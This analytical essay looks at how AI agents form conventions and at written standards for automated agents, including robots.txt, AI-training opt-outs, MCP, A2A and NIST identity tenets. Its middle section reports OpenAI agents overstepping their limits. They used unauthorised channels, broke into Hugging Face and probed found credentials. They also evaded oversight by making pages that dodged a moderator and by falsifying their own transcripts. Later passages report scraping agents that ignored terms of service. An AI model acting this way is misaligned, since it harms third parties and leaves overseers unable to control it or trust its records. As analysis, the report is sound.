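An experiment could build on the naming game. Once one group of agents has settled on the letter J and another on R, the experimenter would add newcomers that run on a different company's model and give some of them a written rule.

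| Test | Existing practice | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Restatement** | Everyone uses J | "Use J" |
| **Selection** | Two newly merged groups use J and R | "Use J" |
| **Replacement** | Everyone uses J | "Use R" |
| **Announcement alone** | None yet | "Use J" |
| **Practice alone** | Everyone uses J | None |

Comparing the first and last rows would show how much sooner newcomers match the others if they have a text. The replacement row is the hardest test, because the text and the group's practice conflict. With the usual payoffs of 100 and −50, a newcomer who alone obeys the text in a group that uses J scores 150 points less per interaction than one who follows the group. If the newcomer expects a share *s* of its partners to use R, obeying the text gives it a higher expected score only when *s* is more than one half.

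A fine *f* for using J lowers that share to (150 − *f*)/300. With a fine of 75 points, obeying would be worthwhile for any agent that expected a quarter of its partners to obey. An agent that expected none of them to obey would need to face a fine above 150. Varying the fine would therefore measure how far agents trust others to follow a text, which an announcement alone cannot show.

The experimenter would need to control for several problems that have misled earlier researchers. J and R should swap places in half the runs, because a group may prefer one of them. Each agent should see the letters in its own random order. Some runs should reward mismatches, to check that the agents respond to payoffs at all.

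The source of the text matters most. Developers train LLMs to follow instructions, so an agent that finds "Use R" in its operator's instructions may obey without considering what anyone else will do. Other agents should receive the same sentence as a notice from another company's agent or as the result of an open lottery. If newcomers follow it only when it comes from their own operator, it works as a command, and a rule between companies would need every operator to issue it. If they also follow it when it comes from the lottery, as McAdams and Nadler's players did, publishing the rule might be enough wherever the agents have no stronger reason to disagree.

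## Conventions observed among deployed AI agents

The fullest records of agents settling on shared habits outside the laboratory come from two incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation. OpenAI was training or testing the agents at the time, so neither group was working for customers, but nobody had set up a game for them or given them a list of names to choose from.

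The first incident took place on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited about 20 times in ten years. According to tbreak, agents doing web-research tasks first managed to write to it on 24 May and began addressing one another in June. OpenAI had meant them only to read. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, later reconstructed what the agents wrote. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) gives about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves, though each name may not represent a separate agent. Edit counts also vary with the method. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts, but nearly 17,000 identified agent edits.

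In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another through a shared software cache and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of the agents went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

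### Labels for messages and replies

Messages in the cache began with "zz", usually followed by a word for the kind of message, such as ASK, OFFER, IDEA or URG (for urgent). The sender's name came next, then often the recipient's, and often a code that appears to give the time. One message that METR dates to 21:13 contains "OS2113". Agents commonly ended a question by telling the recipient how to label the answer. An agent called 9180, for example, asked for replies headed "zzANSWER9180", which it could then pick out from thousands of other entries.

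The answer label fits Lewis's definition of a convention well, because it helps only if the other agent uses it too, and a different label would have worked equally well. The "zz" prefix fits less clearly. The tool that agents used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so a message starting with "zz" appeared near the top whether or not anyone else used the prefix. The agent that started the main board may have got the idea from a repository named "zzhacked" that it happened to see.

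The wiki agents also used a naming prefix, but to protect pages from a moderator rather than to make messages easy to find. Simon reports that when the moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names starting "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. Someone listing agents' customs from the texts alone could easily record the two uses of a prefix as the same custom.

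The vocabulary in the cache was never fully uniform. METR's examples include both ASK and Q for questions, and both MAILBOX and INBOX for an agent's personal folder. The agents still seem to have understood one another, even when a message gave almost no context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, agents from different developers might need a much more explicit format.

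### Inventing the mailbox twice

By the evening of 9 July, the main list of messages had become very long. An agent called AIC71C created a folder for its own mail and announced it to the others, but nobody ever posted there.

About five hours later, another agent, 23619E, ran into the same crowding and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. It noted in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. A few minutes later, it looked for an inbox where it could write to 23619B, which was probably working on the same task. It found none and posted to the main list as before.

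Agent 23619E used its new method only where the other agent had adopted it. This is close to the practical test for telling a convention from a shared habit.

23619B first wrote to the new inbox about five hours later and eventually opened its own. The practice then spread. Another agent looked at someone else's inbox about seven minutes after it appeared and made one for itself, reasoning that its own folder might be shorter than the main list. That inbox collected 124 entries. In all, METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

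The second attempt may have succeeded because 23619E had colleagues with a reason to write to it repeatedly, though AIC71C also had a particular correspondent in mind. With so few cases, the success could have been luck.

The boards also arose more than once. Some agents had started one about five hours before the main board, and the main board's founder did not know about the earlier one. Parallel invention shows that an idea comes easily to a model, but it is poor evidence that the agents learned the practice from one another. Simon points out that similar instructions, shared training or the same available tools could all explain why agents invented the same thing separately.

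### HOLD, VETO and the missing owner

The agents in the cache developed the markers HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid undoing one another's work on shared files. Judging by METR's examples, agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed step, and the "owner" was the agent in charge of a particular file.

In the best example, agent B owned a file that its team needed. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only B was supposed to write to that file. D asked in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It found a precedent in which agent C had waited and then replaced a file in an emergency. D therefore announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and said it would hold off writing.

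Other cases went less well. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead before anyone could have answered. Another had posted a HOLD but found that somebody had changed its shared repository. In its reasoning, it called the culprit reckless or malign and decided to reverse all the changes and post a VETO. If the other agent had felt equally entitled to do this, the two could have kept overwriting each other indefinitely, because nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

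Reply labels caused less trouble than holds partly because of the payoffs. An agent that mislabels a reply defeats its own purpose, because nobody finds the message, whereas one that ignores a hold may finish its own work sooner at another's expense. Holds are therefore closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

One agent noted that many others were breaking a hold and that it could keep respecting the hold anyway. Under a Lewisian convention, an agent has no reason to conform once others have stopped, so the remark may reflect a sense of obligation. But this is a single remark, METR could publish it only in paraphrase, and a model's stated reasons may not match what caused its behaviour.

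### Signatures

Any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating others, then announced that future go-aheads would need a signature. The scheme worked in three steps:

1. An agent published a public key next to its name.
2. It signed later messages with a matching private key, which it kept secret.
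3. Other agents used the public key to check that the holder of the private key had signed.

This proved only that a message came from whoever had first published a key under that name. No authority had confirmed the name, so the first agent to claim it kept it, much as the Tribune's station did with its frequency.

At least 19 agents had posted keys by the end of the day, and METR counted 429 signed messages. Several agents checked the signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. The practice started after a large share of the agents had stopped running, so the low figures are not evidence that the rest rejected it.

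### Message board or social network

Investigators and journalists called both places message boards. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people communicate in disasters, argues that the agents had built social networks. He compares the agents' conventions to hashtags. During the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, people on Twitter used several competing tags until responders agreed on one.

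Simon worked from published accounts, taking behaviour that the investigators had already found striking and looking for matching concepts in disaster research. This method is likely to find matches, and it cannot show how common the behaviour was. The comparison with hashtags is also loose, since people often use hashtags to show solidarity, and Simon sees no evidence that the agents used their labels this way.

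He is more persuasive when he separates how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authorised limits. Many agents in the cache falsely believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. They got this idea from a paper about the test and repeated it to one another. A signature could show which agent had repeated the claim, but not whether the claim was true.

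The agents' belief about the scorer also affected the evidence they left. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all of them apparently small tests. Simon suggests that the agents supported checks that helped them and undermined those that obstructed them, though he concedes these may have been different agents. Anyone who uses agents' logs to establish their custom therefore faces a problem like that of the London judges, whose merchant witnesses would sign whatever a colleague needed.

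### How far to trust the record

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence from the cache. OpenAI let the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts but has not published them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

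The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and too much text to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of this model. The investigators warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. Orderly episodes like D's countdown may therefore be unusual. The wiki messages are easier to check because the Nightingale Collective's reconstruction is public.

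Both groups also came from the same developer. Around 95% of the agents in the cache were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI research model. One researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. According to Simon, OpenAI thinks this kind of training led to the tendency to open unauthorised channels. Some of what looks like agreement among agents may therefore be habits they already had.

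The tendency also appears beyond these two places. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages to one another. METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents. But these cases show different companies' agents doing similar things separately, which is much weaker evidence than if they had agreed on a convention.

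### Moltbook

Agents belonging to many different people met on Moltbook, which Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes as a Reddit-style site where only AI agents post and humans watch. Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, started the site, which attracted hundreds of thousands of agents in early 2026.

It is hard to tell how much of what the agents on Moltbook wrote was their owners' idea. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* notes that comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all, but warns that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. This matters most for posts that look like lawmaking. One agent founded "The Claw Republic", calling it the "first government & society of molts", and published a manifesto, which its owner may have requested for amusement.

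Researchers disagree about whether the agents formed anything like a society, a dispute Simon summarises. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and another early study, by Lin and colleagues, documented token-based economies, self-declared sovereign groups and the beginnings of governance. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that most agents never returned to their own threads, that agents reciprocated far less than people do on human platforms, and that most comments did not engage with the argument they answered.

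Simon thinks these studies may describe different parts of the same site. If so, the parts with manifestos had written rules, but publishing a manifesto does not show that anyone follows it. Where agents behaved as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe, criticism could hardly have enforced a norm, because an offender who never returned to the thread would not have seen it. The findings Simon reports cover how agents interacted, but not how often they kept a particular rule or how often others objected when an agent broke one.

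Simon explains why Moltbook produced so much less coordination than the cache by pointing out that the agents in the cache had a difficult task that working together could help them solve. But he also cites Silo-Bench, a test in which agents can succeed only by combining what each of them knows. In more than 1,600 runs, they communicated actively but often failed to reach the right joint answer, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks, so a need to coordinate is not enough to make agents coordinate successfully. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that interaction on Moltbook became less hollow when the agents' instructions changed, so the instructions owners give their agents may partly explain the difference.

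### Useful conventions and forbidden ends

The merchants who wrote down insurance customs at Bruges were trading largely for themselves. An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or company whose instructions it is supposed to follow, and a convention can help the agents while harming the principal. One agent in the cache found some credentials, saw that no HOLD applied to them, and apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. It treated the other agents' prohibitions as settling the question, although OpenAI had never authorised any of this activity.

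Anyone codifying such practices therefore has to ask what each one is for. Reply labels, countdowns and signatures would be just as useful in a legitimate project, unlike the "ZZZ" pages, whose purpose was to defeat the moderator. Markers such as HOLD are harder to judge, since they prevent accidents in any shared work but also made the agents better at a project that OpenAI had forbidden.

The records contain some signs of custom as well as convention. Agents that recruited others for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks sometimes pressured them, and one message ended "please honor commit". Agents that set off false alarms apologised to the board. Simon reports at least one case in which an agent vetoed another's proposed action.

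These incidents do not amount to regular enforcement. Simon says we still need a systematic study of how far agents complied and how they responded to violations. The agents also had few ways to punish anyone. An offender could take a new name, and METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, so a bad reputation could matter for only a few days.

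In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) include consequences for violations in their definition of a valid agent society, and conclude that no such society exists yet. They expect the platform hosting the agents to impose the rules. On the wiki, the moderator imposed a consequence by deleting pages, and the agents responded by making backups.

The signatures may be the best test of whether a practice can bind newcomers. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the old board and began signing messages too, using the method they had learned from the first group. They had played no part in the mix-up over names that led to the practice. METR did not investigate them because its agreement with OpenAI covered events only up to 13 July.

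## Written standards for automated agents: which followed practice

The agents in OpenAI's two incidents improvised their labels and signatures, but other automated software has long had written rules. The oldest in general use are for crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, for example to build a search engine's index. A website's administrator can add a short text file, robots.txt, that lists the parts of the site crawlers should leave alone. Programmers followed this arrangement voluntarily for 28 years before a standards body published it, which makes it the closest parallel among machines to a custom that was later codified.

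### From a mailing list to a standard

According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some web crawlers swamped servers with requests in 1993 and 1994, and others kept following endless generated pages or triggered scripts meant for people, such as voting forms. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, proposed that each site keep a file at a standard address. The site's administrator names a robot in the file, or uses an asterisk to mean all robots, and lists the addresses it should not visit.

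Most of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed to the robots.txt standard on 30 June 1994. Three days later, Koster (1994) told web developers in *ANNOUNCE* that most working robots already used the file or would support it soon. According to the agreed text, nobody enforced the standard.

Robots.txt therefore began as a written text rather than an unwritten habit. Site owners had complaints, but robots seem to have had no settled practice until Koster wrote one down. The later standard recorded existing compliance with his text, much as Parliament adopted Trinity House rules that steamer captains already used.

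Koster later thought his first text was too loose. In a message headed *RFC, draft 1*, he offered a stricter version and called it "more what I should have written in 1994". Crawler operators went on using robots.txt without a formal standard for more than 20 years, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. In 2019, Koster, Illyes and colleagues submitted a new draft, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The IETF approved the final version as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Three of its four authors worked for Google, one of the companies the rule was meant to restrain.

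### What RFC 9309 kept and what it fixed

*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) kept the name, location and basic lines of the robots.txt file, so a site owner with a simple file from 1994 would not have had to change it. Most of the additions deal with cases where two honest programmers could have read the same file differently.

| Situation | Text of 1994 | RFC 9309 |
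|---|---|---|
| **The site has no file** | Robots may go anywhere | The same |
| **A site closes a folder but wants one page in it open** | No way to write this directly | An "allow" line; the most specific rule wins |
| **The server breaks down when the crawler asks for the file** | Not covered | Stay out of the whole site; after a long failure, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing |
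| **The crawler has an old copy** | Not covered | Normally use it for no more than 24 hours |
| **Two sets of rules name the same crawler** | Not covered | Combine them |

Many sites include a "crawl-delay" line in robots.txt, which sets how many seconds crawlers should wait between requests. The RFC allows crawlers to interpret such extra lines but does not define this one, so it remains a convention outside the standard.

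The wording on obedience became weaker during drafting. Crawlers were "expected to obey" the rules in the IETF's June 2022 draft, but are "requested to honor" them in the published RFC. Both versions add that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and the RFC advises anyone who wants to keep crawlers out to use a security measure such as a login.

The RFC uses the word "must" many times. For example, a crawler that downloads the file must follow the rules it can read. These requirements define what a crawler has to do to conform to the standard, but the RFC doesn't oblige anyone to conform.

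### Which crawlers obey

The best measurements come from a Duke University study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which tested four versions of robots.txt on a busy website for two weeks each. The first barely restricted anything. The second asked for a 30-second delay between requests, the third disallowed everything except one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

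Across all the bots, the compliance rates for the three restrictions were 62%, 31% and 26%. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. That is probably true, but the figures exaggerate the effect, because a crawler that already visits slowly meets a 30-second delay without changing its behavior, and a bot that visited only once counted as fully compliant. Compliance varied far more between individual bots than the averages suggest.

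| Bot and operator | Had the operator promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One folder only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClaudeBot** (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPTBot** (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| **ChatGPT-User** (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| **Applebot** (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| **PerplexityBot** (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
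| **Bytespider** (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

A public promise was a fairly good guide to behaviour. Of the 18 bots in the results whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt, 11 scored above 90% when the site was closed. None of the ten bots without a known promise scored above 38%. The promise may not have caused the better behaviour, since a large company with a reputation to protect is more likely both to make a promise and to keep it. Some of the failures may also have come from impostors, because any program can use another bot's name.

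An earlier, much smaller study found the same pattern. Six of the seven AI bots that visited its site had promised to respect the file, and all six did. The seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise and did not respect it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) likewise cites evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, which collects web pages for anyone to use, followed the rules as written.

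In the two stricter Duke tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested the file. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, although the standard recommends fetching a fresh copy every day.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to AI agents. The 1994 text defined a robot as a program that retrieves a page and then, recursively, the pages it links to. An agent that opens a single page to answer a user's question does not do this. RFC 9309 uses the broader term "automated clients", but its example is still a search engine following links. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) treats this on-demand fetching separately from periodic crawling, and AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers it. The gap is growing, since *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by users' actions rose more than fifteenfold during 2025.

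Agents that read robots.txt may still not act on it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested how six AI agents behaved when asked to scrape websites. In one setting, the GPT agent fetched robots.txt in 100% of cases and the terms of service in 82.8%, but its compliance rate was 14.2%. In some failures, an agent found that robots.txt permitted scraping and then disregarded the terms of service. This misreads the RFC, under which a permissive robots.txt does not authorise scraping.

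When the instructions included a strong legal warning, Claude's rate of checking robots.txt fell from 100% to 1.6%, and Gemini's from 99.9% to 1.4%. Some of these agents may have decided not to scrape, and so had no reason to read the file. How often agents consult a rule is therefore a poor measure of whether they respect it.

### Why the old bargain weakened

Robots.txt involves two problems with different incentives. Agreeing on the file's name and format is pure coordination, because crawlers won't find a file that a site calls something else. Staying out of a folder that a site has closed to crawlers takes restraint, because the crawler usually gains by going in. Restraint was worthwhile for search engines because they dealt with sites repeatedly. They needed sites to remain open, and the sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

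AI crawlers send publishers far fewer visitors than Google's search crawler does. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. Suppose each visitor earned a publisher 2 cents. A thousand crawled pages would then bring in $1.43 from Google, just over a cent from OpenAI and about 0.03 cents from Anthropic. A publisher who gets so little in return has good reason to close the site to the crawler, and the crawler's operator has little ongoing business with the publisher to lose if it ignores the closure.

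In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Blocking is a private sanction, and it is much stronger than a request in a robots.txt file. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the figures it publishes on how badly they behave.

The change of default also makes robots.txt weaker evidence of what site owners want. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how hosting platforms write part of the signal, and cites an estimate that content management systems or search optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. If a researcher counts sites closed to crawlers as evidence of a custom among publishers, part of that count may reflect one company's default settings.

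### A request in court

Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, sued OpenAI under an American law against circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. It argued that robots.txt was such a measure. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) reports that he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

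Ziff Davis also asked to add allegations that reputable operators configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt, and that OpenAI had encouraged sites to rely on the file before reconfiguring its own crawler to bypass it. Stein (2025) refused the request in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, three days after the first ruling. He held that even if all reputable operators complied, this would not change the "precatory nature" of the file, meaning that it expresses a wish and not a command.

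This ruling is the nearest thing to a test of whether crawler custom is binding, and it went against the custom. But it was narrow. Stein decided that widespread obedience to a request does not turn the request into a technological barrier. He did not decide whether a court could read obedience to robots.txt into a contract as a trade usage, or what would follow if an operator had promised a particular site to obey.

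Sites with a real barrier are in a different position. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a dispute over SearchGuard, which Google uses to control automated access to its search results. The court found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect Reddit's content with SearchGuard, although a court in California had dismissed Google's claims because Google gave too few details about its licences.

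The law is even less settled for agents that act inside a customer's account. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a retailer that won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to have it identify itself as an AI agent. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

### Preferences about AI training

Robots.txt lets a site's owner specify which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what the crawler's operator may do with them afterwards. A newspaper, for example, may want its articles to appear in search results but not be used to train AI. The IETF chartered a working group on AI preferences in January 2025, as its chairs recount in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025). The group's charter, on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication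 and auditing.

Even this limited task has proved difficult. Open Future, which has a co-editor on the draft, reports in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus after a July 2025 meeting, with two issues outstanding. A final call for agreement then failed. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a November meeting, describes the group as "back to square one". By March 2026, the editors had removed disputed terms about search and AI output to agree on a minimum, according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which is also AI-generated.

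*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August 2026, has two categories of use, search and the training of generative models. A site can allow or disallow each one, or leave its preference unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. The draft carries a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus, and it lets recipients choose whether to follow a preference.

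The robot authors who worked with Koster mostly shared a problem, and they reached agreement within about a year. By contrast, the members of this group want different things. Some worry, for example, that search engines will demand consent to AI training as a condition of being indexed. No existing practice settles this, so the editors would have to choose between competing interests, and a written standard alone cannot make the losing side accept that choice.

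On 30 October 2026 several companies went ahead without the group. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that the three companies announced they would honour a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, and that Anthropic had started work on it. Under the draft, a site adds rules addressed to a made-up crawler name that stands for AI training. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, Microsoft plans to start in February 2027 and Google sometime that year. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expires on 3 May 2027 unless it is revised.

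The companies' announcement gives publishers one obvious place to state a preference, which the working group had not managed in 21 months. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, complained in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* that the companies were using their combined influence "to force a new de facto standard in place", and that the standard fell far short of what content owners need. His complaint resembles Zdybel's worry that a designed rule can serve its drafters and still gain general acceptance.

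The companies also plan to interpret the same line differently. If a site opts out and has not set Google's existing control separately, Google will stop using its content for training and for some answers in the Gemini apps. Microsoft will have a separate preference for answers. OpenAI says it will honour the opt-out for "foundational" training, which sounds narrower than the draft's definition. The same line could therefore mean something different to each company. Merchants in Bruges had a similar problem when they signed policies under the usage of London and Antwerp but disagreed about what it covered.

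### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Agents also need formats for exchanging messages with tools and with one another, and here agreement came much faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It standardises how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The application and the tool's server tell each other which version and features they support.
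2. The application asks for a list of tools, and the server sends their names, descriptions and required inputs.
3. The AI model picks a tool and supplies the inputs.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result in a standard form.

Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a tool. Ten applications and 50 tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or 60 in all.

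Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, covers how agents deal with one another. Each agent publishes a "card" at a standard address, listing its skills and how to contact it, an arrangement partly based on the same idea as robots.txt. Another agent can then send it a task. The two exchange messages, without having to reveal their internal workings, while the task moves through defined states such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed.

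Companies designed both protocols rather than writing down a custom among agents, though they reused established web formats for the messages. The protocols spread because other companies adopted them. OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, four months after its rival Anthropic released it. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the same organisation, that December. The transfers reassured competitors that no single company could change the protocols to suit itself, but they did not require anyone to use them.

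Incentives explain much of the difference between these protocols and the stalled work on AI preferences. A developer who doesn't use MCP's format gains nothing and loses access to other people's tools, so the format needs no enforcement. Companies could still prefer their own design, as the captains from the Mersey and the Thames preferred their own side, but they cared more about sharing a format than about having theirs chosen.

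### Formats and conduct

A message format specifies how an agent makes an offer but doesn't require the agent to keep its word. Suppose a shipper's agent uses A2A to book freight with a carrier's agent, and the carrier's agent marks the task "completed" without reserving any space. The shipper's agent has been cheated, even though every message was valid under the protocol and the agent understood them all.

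The protocols do contain some rules of conduct for problems that only require coordination. If the connection drops during a streamed A2A task, the agent that sent the task reconnects. Like the tack rule at sea, this rule gives each side a different role.

Restraint is harder to write into a protocol. The MCP specification tells developers to obtain the user's consent before an application runs a tool, but says the protocol cannot enforce this by itself. A2A has no general rule about yielding when two agents try to use the same resource. Developers could add markers like the HOLD and VETO that OpenAI's agents use to the format, but that would not make other agents follow them.

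Enforcing rules of conduct would require knowing who broke them, and the IETF is working on this. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, which is developing cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. This would prevent impostors from posing as a respected crawler. Flanagan finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for web pages and browsers. The W3C also hosts community groups that discuss agent protocols, but their reports do not have the status of W3C standards.

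### NIST's ten tenets

The American government has so far asked industry to lead the development of standards for AI agents, and companies can choose whether to adopt them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance but does not regulate companies, took this approach in its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026.

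NIST began its work on agent identity by asking about practice. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked which identity standards companies used or expected to use, how agents differ from other software, and what support companies were seeing for protocols such as MCP. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST received more than 600 responses.

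*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Harold Booth and three colleagues published on 27 October, sets out ten principles that mostly state what agents' developers should achieve. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from that of the person it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the stakes are higher. The system should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

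These principles would have helped in the OpenAI incidents, where no authority confirmed the agents' names and some agents falsified their own transcripts. But NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so the principles go beyond current practice. They could still take hold, since the crossing rule of 1863 was also new and steamers still follow it. NIST also plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercially available products before it publishes a full practice guide, which gives it a chance to find a flawed rule, like the larboard helm rule, before anyone has to obey it.

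Put to the six questions, the documents differ most in whether they had any practice to record.

| | RFC 9309 | Shared AI-training line | MCP and A2A | NIST's tenets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was there a prior practice?** | Yes, under Koster's text of 1994 | Separate rules for each company's crawler | Separate connectors and formats | Identity systems for people and ordinary software |
| **How many rivals?** | Differing readings of one format | Several company controls, which remain in use | Many | Several existing identity standards |
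| **Who wrote it?** | Koster and Google employees, with IETF review | An Anthropic employee | Anthropic and Google | Government staff and a MITRE researcher, after public comments |
| **Did the text keep the practice?** | Largely | It adds a common signal | It replaced much of it | It builds on it and asks for more |
| **What enforces it?** | Reputation, and sites that block offenders | The companies' own promises | Loss of compatibility | Nothing directly |
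| **What happened afterwards?** | Uneven obedience | Implementation has only begun | Wide adoption | Demonstrations are still to come |

### Where the law comes closest

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving one of these texts legal force. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting copyright, including machine-readable statements by owners who reserve their rights. Providers may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code recognises robots.txt as a main way of making such statements, as Google notes in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*.

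Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is binding. A file that is only a request under RFC 9309 can therefore help to establish a breach of European law, even if the file itself is unchanged. Keller and Thomson wrote their vocabulary for use both where stating a preference creates a legal obligation and where it does not. The duty covers how companies gather material for their models, but not promises between agents or disputes over who should yield.

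## What would count as a custom among AI agents, and who could make it binding

When two companies' agents disagree about an order and the contract does not cover the point, a court may turn to trade usage. Lawyers developed their tests for usage and custom for people and states, but a court could try to apply them to what software does for a company.

### The legal tests

American courts start from section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code. In the version the North Carolina General Assembly enacted, a usage of trade is "any practice or method of dealing" observed regularly enough in a place, vocation or trade "to justify an expectation that it will be observed" in the transaction at hand. Whoever relies on the usage must prove its existence and scope as facts. When the evidence conflicts, the contract's express terms come first, then how the parties have carried out this contract, then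 their earlier dealings with each other, and finally usage of trade.

Article 9 of the UN sales convention, which covers many international sales, binds parties to any usage they have agreed to and any practice they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also treats them as having accepted a usage that they "knew or ought to have known", provided that the usage is "widely known to, and regularly observed by" parties to the same type of contract in that trade. Praštalo, in *Reimagining usages of international trade in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, calls this a legal fiction, because a company can be bound by a usage it has never heard of. The usage need not be worldwide. In 2000 an Austrian court applied a regional set of usages, the *Tegernseer Gebräuche*, to an international sale.

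International law sets the strictest test for custom. Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule of custom exists only where there is "a general practice that is accepted as law". English courts apply a similar test to trade usages. In a 1983 reinsurance case, Lord Justice Slade distinguished what a commercial community habitually does "as a matter of grace" from what it does because the other side has a legal right to demand it.

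### Orders confirmed twice

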